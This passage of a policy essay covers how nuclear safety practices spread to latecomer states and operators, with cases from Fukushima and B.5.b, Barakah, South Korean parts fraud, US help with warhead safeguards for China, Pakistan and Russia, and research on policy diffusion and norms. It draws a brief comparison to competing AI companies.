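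Armenia had a reactor in an earthquake zone, similar in design and age to those at Kozloduy. The EU offered €100 million towards closing it, but Armenia was not a candidate for membership and kept the reactor running past the agreed date of 2004. Money alone was apparently not enough to persuade a country with few other sources of power.

However, people do not learn to run a reactor better by closing one. Bulgarians complained that they had spent heavily on improving the two newer reactors at Kozloduy, and that international reviewers had judged the results favourably. A closure condition works because it is simple and has a date, but this also makes it hard to adjust when the evidence changes.

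### What Japan did with B.5.b

Japan was late to adopt one American reactor safeguard, though it was not a late adopter of nuclear power. By 2011 it was rich, had run reactors for more than forty years and belonged to every important international body. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, paragraph B.5.b of a February 2002 NRC order required American plants to prepare for an explosion or fire that destroyed a large part of the site. According to the Asahi Shimbun's *NISA kept U.S. plans for nuke plant failure to itself*, plants had to keep portable batteries and containers of compressed air, write instructions for opening vent valves and running cooling systems by hand, and train operators to do it. This equipment would help with a total loss of power from any cause.

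*Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents*, a chapter of the 2012 report by the government's Investigation Committee, gives the fullest account of how Japan's regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), handled the measures. A senior NISA official visited the NRC in March 2006 to learn how the Americans were dealing with aircraft attacks. Others went in May 2008, on condition that they made no notes or recordings. NISA then asked for the main text of B.5.b, and the NRC refused. The Japan Times' *NRC briefed NISA on contingencies Tepco in dark* (2012) reports that a NISA official told the press the Americans had forbidden the agency to discuss the briefings with outsiders, including utilities, and had given it nothing in writing. But the committee found that in January 2007 NISA obtained the material from the 2006 visit.

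NISA followed up on what it had heard, but treated it as a matter of aircraft crashes. In 2009 it studied what a crash would do to a plant. In June 2010 it decided that an accidental crash was too unlikely for designers to need to consider. In January 2011, after a year of internal review, it adopted a plan to make rules step by step. It was arranging another discussion with the NRC when the earthquake struck that March.

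Officials told the committee that they had moved at this pace because they had too few people, thought terrorism less likely in Japan, and felt unable to involve the utilities until they had a system for protecting secrets. The head of NISA's emergency division said that since 1992 Japanese accident planning had meant making clever use of equipment already at the plant, and that it had not occurred to him to bring in pumps from outside. He grasped the value of the American approach during the first two days of the accident.

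American secrecy explains part of the delay, but less of it after the NRC published a draft rule with similar requirements in September 2007 and the final rule in March 2009. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran the plant at Fukushima, later compiled a list of published clues that it had missed. TEPCO's *How Did We Come to Know about B.5.b* (2012) is subtitled "It Passed by Our Unobservant Eyes Many Times". The clues included a 2006 American study that recommended water sprays for damaged fuel pools, and European requirements for new reactors that had addressed portable equipment as early as 2001.

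The tsunami of 11 March 2011 flooded the generators and many of the batteries at Fukushima Daiichi. Just after midnight, the plant's director ordered preparations to vent steam from the first reactor's containment. Workers opened the valves at about 2:30 that afternoon, roughly an hour before a hydrogen explosion blew the building apart. The Japanese parliament's commission, NAIIC, concluded that the accident "may have been preventable" if NISA had passed on B.5.b and TEPCO had put the measures in place. The measures might still have failed, because the wave carried off vehicles and heavy machinery and could have taken portable pumps too. When American inspectors checked the B.5.b equipment at their own plants that spring, they found some of it out of order or stored where an earthquake or flood could destroy it.

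It is also doubtful that TEPCO would have acted on advice alone. One of its officials told the Asahi Shimbun that the company could have acted if instructed to. But NAIIC found that TEPCO had resisted new safety rules for years, partly because they might interrupt operations or help people who sued it. From 2010, when the regulators began leaning towards binding rules on severe accidents, the utilities lobbied for delay. TEPCO had also postponed its own deadline for an earthquake review from 2009 to 2016, and by March 2011 it had done none of the reinforcement that the first three reactors needed.

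Japan had already adopted another American safeguard largely on paper. In 1988 the NRC required plants to withstand a total loss of alternating current for a set number of hours. A Japanese working group examined the American rule and concluded in 1993 that typical Japanese reactors satisfied it, although Japan's own guideline required plants to withstand only about 30 minutes. The Investigation Committee found that the group never discussed external events as a cause of such a blackout. The group's secretariat had asked the utilities to write down why 30 minutes was enough, and the final report closely followed TEPCO's answer. The batteries at Fukushima were calculated to last eight hours or more, but the calculation did not allow for seawater.

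The IAEA's emergency zones also met resistance in Japan. The agency's guidance called for people within about five kilometres of a large reactor to leave as soon as operators saw signs of serious damage, before any radiation escaped. States don't have to adopt such standards. When a working group there tried to introduce the zone in 2006, the nuclear regulator, NISA, objected that it would alarm residents. One of the country's nuclear safety commissioners recalled NISA's head telling them over lunch, "Don't wake a sleeping child." The group put a reference to the zone in an appendix. When the first evacuation order came on the evening of 11 March 2011, only a fifth of the residents of the town that hosted the plant knew about the accident.

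A ten-year review by the Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2026) describes Japan's approach as "homework style" regulation. The regulator sets requirements, the operator meets them, and both believe that this makes the plant safe. American executives had admitted to the same error in 1979. The review finds traces of it even in the stricter rules that Japan wrote after the accident. It also cites an earlier inquiry, which noted how easily operators in such a system can excuse themselves by saying that they met the government's standards.

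### The Emirates and South Korea

The United Arab Emirates had no reactors and hardly any nuclear engineers when it announced its plans in 2008. It followed the IAEA's Milestones approach, a guide that takes a country through 19 issues, from legislation and staffing to waste, in three phases before it operates a reactor. William Travers, formerly the NRC's most senior staff official, became the first head of the UAE's nuclear regulator, and Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, chaired a board of foreign advisers. At the end of 2009 the country ordered four reactors from a South Korean group for about $20 billion.

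The first reactor at Barakah was due to start in 2017. The builders had largely finished it by 2018, but the operators needed more training. The regulator did not issue a licence until February 2020, and the reactor started that August. The Emirates kept to a safety practice under some pressure by leaving the reactor idle until its staff were ready. But it had unusual advantages: it could afford the delay, had gas to burn in the meantime, and could hire people who already had the tacit knowledge. The plant has also operated for too few years to show what will happen when those people leave.

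South Korea, which built Barakah, was having more trouble with its own reactors. It had run reactors since 1978 and belonged to WANO. In February 2012 its oldest reactor lost all power for 12 minutes during maintenance, and the plant's managers hid the incident for a month. That November the government disclosed that suppliers had forged quality certificates for thousands of parts, and it shut two reactors while workers replaced the parts. In May 2013 the regulator found that a testing company had falsified results for control cables in four newer reactors. These cables carry signals to safety equipment in an accident. By October prosecutors had indicted about 100 people.

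South Korea's rules required the routine certification of parts, and the country appeared to carry it out. Everyone in the chain had a reason to let a certificate pass, because a failed test would delay a reactor and the supplier would lose its contract. Tip-offs exposed the fraud, since visiting peers who watch a control room are unlikely to notice a false laboratory report. The regulator then kept reactors closed through the summer of 2013, even though the country was close to running out of electricity. Cables for the reactor that served as the model for Barakah also failed when inspectors had them retested, and replacing them delayed that reactor's start.

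### Whether the lesson depends on there being no race

Knowledge alone changed little in these cases. NISA had received two briefings, TEPCO had access to the Federal Register, and the designers of the Chernobyl reactor had the results from Ignalina. Practices lasted where someone from outside the plant understood the work well enough to judge it and could penalise the owner for ignoring that judgement. INPO filled this role in the United States, backed by the insurers and the NRC, and the EU filled it in Eastern Europe. The Emirates created such a body before there were any plants to regulate. Japan's regulator had the legal power but not enough independence or expertise to use it.

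Nuclear power may have been an easy case, because utilities share a reputation and, unlike AI companies, do not compete to finish first. James Ellis, a retired admiral who led INPO, explains its success in similar terms. American utilities mostly served separate regions, used nearly identical technology and had no trade secrets to protect, and one accident had shaken them all. Other industries have found INPO hard to copy. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill called on oil companies to transform their safety culture, under the motto "Safety is not proprietary". But the companies compete for the same oilfields, and the safety centre they founded sits inside their own trade association and has far less power over its members than INPO has.

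The objection holds for INPO's method, which needs members who are willing to let one another inspect their plants. It applies much less to insurance, licences or conditions of entry to a market. The EU's entry conditions for Lithuania and Bulgaria did not depend on either country feeling responsible for the other's reputation. Reactor operators also faced pressure to hurry, although not from racing a rival. Davis-Besse's operator put off an inspection to keep the plant running, and TEPCO fought rules that might have interrupted its reactors' operation. Japan's utilities shared a reputation, yet they used their federation to resist regulation together.

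American nuclear power now has something closer to a race. In May 2025 President Trump set a goal for new reactors in a government pilot programme to sustain nuclear reactions by 4 July 2026. Camacho found that only one of the nine companies in the programme had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. An adviser to one of the others said it was too early for the company to commit, since INPO's model might need changes for small reactors and the NRC had not yet settled how it would oversee them. That is a fair point, because the system developed around large plants. Another company hoped to join within the year. Insurers may persuade the rest, because they consult INPO's standards when deciding whether to cover a reactor. Meanwhile, the NRC was planning fewer inspections of power plants because it considered the industry's own safety culture so strong.

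## 1990 to 2022: China, Pakistan and Russia, and how new nuclear states behaved

A country with its first power reactor can hire foreign operators and invite inspectors in, as the Emirates did, but a country with its first nuclear weapons can do very little of this. The people who know most about controlling warheads work for governments that it may one day have to fight. The United States still gave some help of this kind to China in the 1990s, to Pakistan after 2001 and to Russia from the end of the Cold War. China asked for warhead locks and did not get them, Pakistan accepted training but refused American technology, and Russia built a new system with American assistance.

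### Ding's theory of simple and complex safeguards

The United States has sometimes taught other countries, even enemies, how to prevent an unauthorised nuclear explosion, and has sometimes refused. Most explanations focus on the risks to the country giving help, such as political embarrassment or the spread of weapon secrets. Ding (2024), in *Keep your enemies safer*, puts more weight on the technology itself.

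With some safeguards, such as the first American coded switches, the idea is nearly all there is to pass on. To build the later locks, which disabled a tampered weapon, engineers need tacit knowledge of how the lock affects the rest of the weapon, and they have to get it from people who have built one. The experienced side has to answer questions without giving away its own designs. The newcomers have to describe their weapons and then believe the answers. Few weapon scientists would do that with strangers, so Ding expects complex safeguards to pass only where the scientists on both sides have come to trust one another. A two-by-two table combines the two conditions:

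| | Little trust between scientists | Established trust |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple safeguard** | The idea can still pass | The idea passes easily |
| **Complex safeguard** | The transfer fails | The transfer can succeed |

Ding tests this theory on four cases of American sharing of nuclear safety technology, partly using 20 interviews. In the 1960s, the Soviet Union received a simple idea despite having hardly any trust with the United States. China in the 1990s and Pakistan after 2001 wanted or needed complex devices, but trust was lacking. Russia's project after the Cold War was also complex, but its scientists had colleagues in the American laboratories. The theory would be in doubt if scientists who barely knew each other had shared a modern warhead lock, or if a long and friendly collaboration had repeatedly failed to produce one.

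### China asks for locks

Scientific exchange between the United States and China resumed after the political opening of the early 1970s. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, calls China "a latecomer in all" the nuclear fields concerned and "eager to learn". Hecker is a former director of the Los Alamos laboratory and took part in much of the exchange that followed.

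According to Ding, Chinese weapon scientists asked for PALs during exchanges that lasted from 1990 to 1999. China had gone without American locks since its first bomb test in 1964, relying largely on keeping warheads apart from missiles, which makes a lock less urgent. The request is still good evidence that Chinese scientists knew of the practice and wanted it. The Americans did not supply the locks but shared basic methods for protecting nuclear material, and in 1998 the two sides held a joint demonstration in Beijing of equipment for guarding and counting it.

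In May 1999 a US House committee chaired by Christopher Cox published a report that accused China of stealing American warhead designs. Scholars at Stanford disputed much of it, but the exchanges between the laboratories stopped, and scientists now risked an investigation if they answered a Chinese colleague's question about locks.

The United States and China later resumed contact, mostly about securing nuclear material that terrorists might steal. In January 2011 the two governments agreed to set up a nuclear security training centre in Beijing, which opened in 2016. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes a Stanford programme with Chinese experts that ran between 2014 and 2020 and drew on friendships from the earlier period of contact. NTI (2026), an American non-profit organisation, reported that rivalry between the two countries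 had derailed official work on nuclear security by July 2026. NTI was continuing an unofficial dialogue at the Beijing centre. Advice on guards and cameras thus resumed after one political break and may survive another, whereas talks about warhead locks ended in 1999 before producing any locks.

### Pakistan accepts the fences

Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, two weeks after India did. In August 2001 two retired Pakistani nuclear scientists, Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood and Chaudhry Abdul Majeed, met Osama bin Laden in Afghanistan and discussed how to build a bomb. After the September 11 attacks, US Secretary of State Colin Powell offered Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, help with nuclear security.

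The offer went to the Strategic Plans Division (SPD), the military body that runs Pakistan's arsenal. Feroz Khan, in *Nuclear Security in Pakistan*, writes that the division accepted training but declined American technology, which it thought intrusive or likely to expose secrets. Khan is a retired brigadier who once directed the division's arms control work, so he knows its reasoning well and has some stake in its reputation.

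The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, says the United States provided more than $100 million for this kind of help between 2001 and 2007. The money paid for fences, sensors, detection equipment and courses. *Managing the Danger from Pakistan's Nuclear Stockpile* puts the sum at about one per cent of all American aid to Pakistan in that period. Pakistan did not let the donors check how it used the money. Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, a former intelligence chief at the US Department of Energy, admitted that there was "not a lot of transparency" about the spending but thought it "money well spent", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons* (2016).

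Pakistan received no American PALs. One obstacle was that Pakistan would have had to reveal how its warheads worked so that American locks could fit them. "No country shares such secrets," Khan writes, although France had told the Americans a good deal about its weapons in the 1970s. But Pakistani planners feared an American raid on their arsenal, which France had no reason to expect. Musharraf reportedly moved the weapons to at least six new secret sites as the United States prepared to attack the Afghan Taliban, and he later said that protecting the arsenal was one of his reasons for siding with Washington.

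According to Ding, Pakistanis also feared that an American lock might contain a hidden "kill switch". The fear was reasonable, whether or not anyone would have built one. An advanced PAL can disable a warhead after too many wrong codes, and the buyer cannot easily verify that nothing else will trigger this. A fence doesn't carry this risk, because the buyer can inspect all of it and take it down.

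### Russia builds TOBOS

American and Soviet weapon scientists began working together before the Soviet Union collapsed. In 1988 American scientists took instruments to the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, and Soviet scientists took theirs to Nevada, so that each side could measure one of the other's explosions. They spent weeks in each other's compounds and had to agree on cables, calibration and what each side was allowed to see. The collaboration grew after 1991 because Russian laboratories were short of money and the American government feared that Russia might lose warheads or staff.

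These contacts led to TOBOS, a warhead-monitoring system that the Russians built with American help. Such a system has to suit the weapons it monitors, so nobody could have bought it off the shelf. For Ding, TOBOS shows that a complex safeguard can pass between former enemies whose engineers know each other well.

But Russia was hardly a late adopter. Its laboratories had designed nuclear weapons for forty years and its soldiers had guarded thousands of them. The Americans supplied money and advice to people who could have built much of the system alone. Ding's theory attributes the success to trust, but the skill of the Russian engineers would explain much of it. A newcomer with the same partners but fewer engineers might have gained much less from the collaboration.

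### Politics, law and the fear of rewarding a new bomb

Political friendship alone predicts these outcomes badly. The Soviet Union learned about locks for nuclear weapons within months of the Cuban missile crisis. Pakistan was an American ally in the war in Afghanistan and received billions of dollars, but it refused American devices.

Law did matter in Pakistan's case. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) recognises only the five countries that tested before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states, and forbids them to help any other country acquire nuclear weapons or control over them. Whether a lock counts as such help is open to argument, because it restricts the use of an existing weapon. Khan notes that the exception in American law for sharing lock technology covers only the five recognised states. Even a trusting Pakistani government would therefore have had difficulty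 getting a PAL. But China is one of the five, so this restriction can't explain the refusal in the 1990s. Nixon's officials had also found a way around the law when they wanted to help France.

Another objection to assistance is that it rewards a country for building the bomb, and that other countries will notice. This objection applied to Pakistan, which had tested only three years before Powell's offer. But it would have made little sense to withhold a lock from China in 1995 to punish a test in 1964.

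China is therefore the most useful case for Ding. The law allowed more, there was no new proliferation to punish and the Chinese had asked for the device. The American side still held back, and the exchanges ended amid accusations of espionage. Even here, trust between scientists is hard to separate from relations between governments, because Congress destroyed the trust. Trust and government relations moved roughly together in all four cases. The United States was also the giver in all four, and a theory drawn from the habits of American laboratories may not hold for Chinese or French ones. A better test would be two countries on bad terms whose engineers had stayed close, or two allies whose engineers had never met.

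The theory also explains little about what happens after a safeguard becomes available. The Royal Air Force kept arming its bombs with a bicycle lock key even though British and American weapon scientists trusted each other more than the scientists in any of Ding's cases did.

### Whether a safer weapon invites riskier deployment

The political scientist Peter Feaver describes a conflict between two goals in every nuclear command. Leaders want their weapons always to work when they give the order, and never to go off without one. Almost anything that helps with one goal makes the other harder to achieve. If only the president holds the code, a rogue officer cannot fire, but an enemy who kills the president may leave the country unable to use its weapons. Feaver calls control "assertive" when it stays with the leaders, and "delegative" when officers in the field can use the weapons on their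 own.

Because locks such as permissive action links (PALs) ease this problem, a government that trusts them may move warheads out of storage and closer to the front, as the American military planned to do in Europe. Some people distrust locks for this reason, and Khan lists it among the arguments against giving PALs to Pakistan.

Whether locks make a nuclear state safer can depend on whether it would have moved its warheads into the field without them. As an invented example, suppose a state has 50 warheads in storage, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of unauthorised use in a year, for a total risk of about 1 in 2,000. In the field, the chance for each warhead rises to 1 in 10,000, but a lock cuts it by four fifths, to 1 in 50,000. If the government moves all 50 warheads to the field because it now has locks, the total risk doubles to about 1 in 1,000. If it was going to move them anyway,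 the locks reduce the total risk from about 1 in 200 to about 1 in 1,000.

The argument therefore depends on why states deploy their weapons. Pakistan's reasons had little to do with locks. Around 2000, Indian generals began to speak of fighting a limited war too quickly for Pakistan to respond, an idea later known as Cold Start. In 2011 Pakistan tested Nasr, a missile with a range of about 60 kilometres that can carry a small nuclear warhead and is meant to stop Indian tanks near the border. Pakistan planned to put weapons in the field even though it had received no American PALs. Its own codes may have made Pakistani generals more comfortable with the idea, but outsiders can't tell by how much.

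*Managing Nuclear Proliferation* (Feaver and Niou, 1996) analyzes when the United States should help a new nuclear state with safety. Feaver and Niou argue that the NPT's export controls, by cutting off materials, make it more likely that a country which builds the bomb anyway will build it badly. The United States can then condemn the country and hope it gives up the bomb, attack the country, or accept the bomb and help make it safe.

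In the model, the choice among these options depends on three things. The first is whether the Americans are "purists", who care above all about stopping proliferation, or "pragmatists", who would rather see a safe arsenal than a dangerous one. The second is the other country's size, friendliness and willingness to take risks. The third is how far its nuclear program has progressed, from before it has a weapon to full deployment. The stage matters because helping a country before it has a bomb makes the bomb more attractive, while once it has deployed a whole arsenal, condemnation can prevent very little and an attack may provoke nuclear retaliation.

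Feaver and Niou treat a small enemy such as North Korea as a signalling game, in which neither side knows the other's type and each judges the other by its moves. The game can have more than one equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies where neither side would gain by changing only its own. North Korea prefers the equilibrium in which the United States never attacks, whatever its type, while the United States prefers the one in which North Korea never deploys. An offer of locks would also suggest that the United States did not plan to attack, since a government planning to bomb the weapons would hardly offer to make them safer. North Korea has since tested and deployed nuclear weapons without an American attack, which is roughly the outcome it wanted.

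On the model's factors, China in the 1990s looks like a country to assist, because it was too large to attack and had deployed its weapons long before. But it got no locks, which suggests either that purists were in charge in Washington or that the model leaves something out, possibly Ding's factors of complexity and trust. The model is more useful for identifying what a government should consider than for predicting what it will do.

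### Waltz and Sagan on new nuclear states

All this advice assumes that new nuclear states may be careless without it. Kenneth Waltz argued in 1981 that they would mostly be careful on their own, and he and Scott Sagan later debated the question in a book that went through three editions. The question has become practical again. For CSIS's *Friendly Proliferation* (2026), researchers interviewed 42 American experts about letting allies acquire nuclear weapons, and 40 said people in their circles often discuss it.

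Waltz reasons from the situation states are in, while Sagan reasons from how organisations behave. Sagan had already written a history of accidents and near-accidents with American nuclear weapons. He drew on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who concluded after Three Mile Island that serious accidents are bound to happen in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and too quickly for anyone to intervene. Waltz and Sagan both address four questions.

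| Question | Waltz | Sagan |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | Leaders who want their state to survive | Organisations with routines and interests of their own |
| Will they start wars? | No, because even a few surviving warheads could destroy cities | Officers are inclined towards preventive war, and weak civilians may not stop them |
| Will their weapons survive an attack? | Yes, because a small arsenal is easy to hide | Often not, because routines give the weapons away |
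| Will they avoid accidents and unauthorised use? | Yes, because owners of a few precious weapons guard them closely | Not reliably, because of secrecy, poverty and short warning times |

Waltz's argument depends on all four of his answers. Sensible leaders, for example, don't make anyone safer if they don't really control the weapons. Sagan claims only that disasters are more likely than Waltz thinks, which is harder to refute because years without a disaster are compatible with it. But a near miss is also weaker evidence for Sagan than his supporters sometimes suggest, because the United States and the Soviet Union had many near misses and avoided nuclear war.

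South Asia's record on war is mixed. In February 1999 the prime ministers of India and Pakistan met in Lahore and agreed on a framework for reducing nuclear risks, as the Stimson Center's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Between India and Pakistan* recounts. That spring Pakistani troops crossed into the Kargil district of Indian-held Kashmir, and the two countries fought for about two months. Pakistan's army had planned the operation, and whether it properly informed the prime minister is still disputed. This is close to what Sagan would predict. Yet India did not cross the line that divides Kashmir, and Pakistan eventually withdrew, so a supporter of Waltz can argue that nuclear weapons kept the fighting small.

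Former members of the Clinton administration say that the Pakistani military began preparing nuclear missiles during the fighting. Musharraf, then chief of the army, wrote that Pakistan's nuclear capability was not yet operational. Both sides had something to gain from their version, since the Americans had helped to end the crisis and Musharraf was defending an operation he had planned.

### Pakistan's copy of American controls

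Before 1998 Pakistan had no formal command for its nuclear weapons. The president, the prime minister, the army chief and the heads of two rival laboratories made the decisions informally. The programme's security was meant to keep out foreign spies and protect the scientists' freedom to work, and the security managers had no authority to question what the scientists did. A. Q. Khan, who ran one of the laboratories, used that freedom to supply enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. How much his superiors knew is uncertain, but either possibility weakens Waltz's argument, because the leaders of a new nuclear state had either lacked control over their most important secret or chosen to spread the technology.

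Pakistan then built up its controls quickly. The Strategic Plans Division began work in early 1999, and Musharraf announced a National Command Authority above it in February 2000. Khan (2019), in *Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)*, reports that the division studied the command systems of all the major nuclear powers. India, by contrast, prioritized publishing a nuclear doctrine.

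Pakistan copied personnel screening most directly. The United States has a Personnel Reliability Program for people who work with nuclear weapons, and Pakistan set up a programme of the same name for soldiers and a matching one for civilians. The division reviews security clearances every three, six or twelve months, monitors officials' movements and runs daily counter-intelligence work. Inspectors arrive without notice to check that the amounts of nuclear material match the records. Sensitive work requires at least two people, and sometimes three. The National Command Authority Act of 2010 allows up to 25 years in prison for leaking secrets, and it covers retired staff, presumably because of Mahmood and Majeed.

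Training can teach screening procedures, but screening also depends on judgement about individuals, which is difficult anywhere. In January 2011 a police bodyguard murdered Salmaan Taseer, the governor of Punjab, because Taseer had criticised the blasphemy laws. The guard had no connection with nuclear weapons, but he had passed vetting in Pakistan. The country's Strategic Plans Division (SPD) may screen people better, since it has more money than the police and fewer people to watch.

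The evidence on coded locks (PALs) conflicts. DNA's *The man who secures Pak nukes* cites a report by the Landau Network, an Italian group, in which the head of the SPD, Khalid Kidwai, said Pakistan's weapons had no PALs. According to the Congressional Research Service, former Pakistani military officials have said the country developed PALs without American help. Both statements could be true if Kidwai's came first, and people from the Landau Network did meet him in early 2002. Khan, who worked in the division, says only that the warheads "likely have some codes" that the division releases on the authority's orders. He doubts that the technology matches that of the Cold War superpowers.

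If he is right, Pakistan adopted the idea of the lock and built a simpler version, as Ding's theory predicts for a country without trusted foreign colleagues. Even so, the lock might not stop a determined thief.

Pakistan's main protection is to store its warheads apart from its missiles in peacetime, probably in pieces. Samar Mubarakmand, one of the scientists behind the bomb, said that the parts of a weapon are kept in three or four different places. A thief would have to steal from several of them. But more sites mean more guards to corrupt, and the Congressional Research Service points out that the nuclear core is easier to remove from a weapon in pieces. Pakistan seems to have kept to the practice even in 2001 and 2002, when it and India had their armies mobilised against each other for ten months. There were no reports that it had joined warheads to missiles.

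That may not last. Khan applies to Pakistan a paradox that Sagan has pointed out. Weapons in storage are safe from thieves but exposed to an enemy strike, while weapons scattered around the countryside are hard for an enemy to hit but also hard for their owners to control. Waltz expects a new nuclear state to achieve both survival and safety, but measures that help with one can undo the other. Khan expects that in a crisis short-range missiles would leave their garrisons and the system could shift towards "partial pre-delegation", under which field commanders have standing orders to follow if they lose contact. If Indian forces were advancing, he thinks the need for the weapons always to work would probably take priority. Rose Gottemoeller, then a senior American arms control official, said in 2016 that battlefield weapons "cannot be made as secure" once a country deploys them. In July of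 that year, a former Pakistani official said Pakistan had not yet deployed them.

On the scale of adoption, Pakistan knew about American screening and two-person rules, announced its own versions and appears to carry them out. The crisis of 2001–02 is some evidence that it keeps one of its practices under pressure. Nearly all of this evidence comes from Pakistani officers or from Americans who depended on them. Hoodbhoy and Mian (2016) describe how Pakistan's leaders answered foreign fears with repeated assurances. A letter to the editor, the Arms Control Association's *“Trust Us” Is Not Enough in Pakistan*, objects that the state had failed to protect its constitution from coups or its leading politicians from assassins. No outside body can inspect the weapons, and Khan writes that Pakistan has held no public debate about whether the system would work in a war. The Bulletin of the Atomic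 Scientists' *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025* (2025) warns that its estimate of the arsenal's size carries considerable uncertainty and that the arsenal could grow further.

Still, the worst predictions have not come true. A paper from IDSA, an Indian research institute, noted that Pakistan neither collapsed nor fell to Islamist rule in 2009, when some American experts thought both were possible. There is no public evidence that anyone has stolen a Pakistani warhead.

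### India's missile lands in Pakistan

The accident closest to what Sagan feared happened in India, which had stronger civilian control and a longer nuclear history than Pakistan. On 9 March 2022 an unarmed BrahMos cruise missile launched from an air force base near Sirsa, in Haryana. It flew for about seven minutes and came down roughly 125 kilometres inside Pakistan, where it damaged a wall in a residential area but hurt nobody.

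India announced the accident only on 11 March, after the Pakistani military had gone public. It blamed a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance, according to DW's *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan* (2022). Five months later, it instead blamed three officers and dismissed them, after a court of inquiry found that they had departed from standard procedures, as DW's *India fires officers for Pakistan missile mishap* (2022) reports. When one of the three challenged his dismissal in court, the air force said the crew had left the missiles' combat connectors plugged into a junction box, which made a launch possible.

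The inquiry probably did not find the underlying cause of the accidental BrahMos launch. The Quint's *BrahMos ‘Misfire’* questions how the air force assigned the blame. Crews sometimes forget to unplug things, and dismissals don't fix a launcher that fires a missile when they do. The defence minister had told parliament in March that the government was reviewing its operating and maintenance procedures. Pakistan asked what mechanisms India had to prevent accidental launches and called for a joint investigation, but India kept the inquiry internal.

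ABC 17 News notes in *India fires three officers for accidentally launching missile into Pakistan* that the BrahMos can carry a nuclear warhead and could reach Islamabad from northern India. Pakistani officers tracking the accidentally launched missile on radar could not see what was inside. Since 2005 the two countries have warned each other before testing ballistic missiles, but the agreement does not cover cruise missiles, and neither government can give advance notice of a launch that nobody intended. Analysts at Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation observe that both governments stayed calm. It helped that there was only one missile, it hit nothing important, and there was no crisis at the time.

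Waltz's supporters can fairly cite the calm that followed the accidental launch, while Sagan's can cite the launch itself. The accident matters for nuclear weapons mainly because of how India's arsenal is changing. While India stored its warheads separately, a mistake with a connector could launch only an unarmed missile. India now keeps some of its ballistic missiles in sealed canisters, which Khan takes as a sign that they may soon carry warheads in peacetime. If they do, preventing the next accident will depend more on locks and crew discipline than on keeping warheads and missiles apart.

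## 1977 to 2013: what research found about how norms and practices spread

The nuclear cases are few, and secrecy hides much of the evidence. Sociologists and political scientists have also studied the spread of more ordinary things, such as treaties, pollution controls and airline inspections, where they could compare hundreds of states or thousands of factories. Some compared organisations that took up a practice with similar ones that did not, which nobody can do with warhead locks.

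### Four ways a practice spreads

Two countries may pass the same law in the same year because one influenced the other, which is diffusion, or because both had the same problem. In their *Introduction* to a collection of articles on the spread of free markets and democracy, Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006) treat independent decisions as the default explanation, which an account of diffusion must improve on. They then describe four ways one government's choice can affect another's.

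The first is coercion, in which a stronger party changes what a weaker one stands to gain or lose, as when the International Monetary Fund (IMF) attaches conditions to its loans. To attribute a reform to coercion, a researcher must show that the IMF favoured it and that the countries which adopted it were the ones that most needed the money. Even then the evidence may be inconclusive, because some governments want the conditions and are glad to have someone else impose them.

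Competition spreads practices between peers. Developing countries were much more likely to sign treaties protecting foreign investors once their main rivals for trade and investment had signed. Competition can also weaken rules. If one government in a group relaxes a strict regulation, the others may follow because they fear losing business. This can happen even if the relaxed rule doesn't attract investors, as long as governments believe it does.

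Learning happens when results elsewhere change what a government believes. The collection's example is the shrinking of public payrolls in rich countries in the 1980s and 1990s. Governments paid close attention to evidence that cuts had helped an economy, as economists of the time had led them to expect, and discounted evidence that a larger public sector had helped.

Safety is harder to learn about than economic growth, because a successful safeguard usually produces no visible event. Suppose a hypothetical company thinks it equally likely that skipping a certain test makes no difference, or that it doubles the yearly chance of a serious accident from 1 to 2 per cent. If ten rivals skip the test for a year without an accident, the company's confidence that the test matters should fall from 50 to about 47 per cent under Bayes' rule, which gives how far evidence should shift a belief. If instead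 it sees a single rival skip the test and have an accident, its confidence should rise to 67 per cent. Companies can learn very little from years without accidents, which may be why reactor operators changed their practices mainly after accidents.

The last mechanism is imitation, which Simmons and colleagues call emulation. A government copies countries it respects or resembles without good evidence that the policy works. Many countries ratified international labour treaties that guaranteed welfare rights, but ratification led to higher welfare spending only in developed countries, because the poorer signatories lacked the money. Simmons and colleagues see this more as a sign of how strong the new norm had become than as bad faith.

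The mechanisms have different implications for a newcomer that sells little or nothing in the leader's market.

| Mechanism | What has to link the newcomer to the leader | If the newcomer does not need the leader's market |
|---|---|---|
| Coercion | Something the leader can withhold | Works only through other things it needs, such as loans or components |
| Competition | The same customers or investors | It follows its own rivals, and may relax its rules when they do |
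| Learning | News of what happened elsewhere | Still works, if it thinks the news applies to it |
| Imitation | Respect, or a wish for standing | Still works, but may stop at an announcement |

The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell had drawn up a similar list in 1983 to explain why organisations in the same field come to look alike. They named coercion, imitation under uncertainty, and the influence of professions. Their example of imitation was late nineteenth-century Japan, which sent officials abroad to study Western courts, armies and postal systems and modelled its own on them. Many later researchers reversed the argument and treated similarity as a cause of spreading. *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, a review of this literature, explains that similarity was meant to be a possible result of spreading.

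The professions matter most for a newcomer outside the leader's market. An engineer who trained abroad, reads the same journals as foreign colleagues and cares about their opinion may bring a practice home even if no customer or government has asked for it.

### The tipping point of a norm

A norm is a shared standard of proper behaviour. Finnemore and Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998) describes three stages in a norm's development. First, a few committed people try to persuade governments. One was Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker who saw the battle of Solferino in 1859 and campaigned for armies to treat medical staff as neutral. Once enough states have agreed, a "cascade" begins, in which other states join because of peer pressure, to gain legitimacy, or because their leaders want to be well thought of. Finally, people take the norm for granted and stop discussing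 it. Many norms never get past the first stage.

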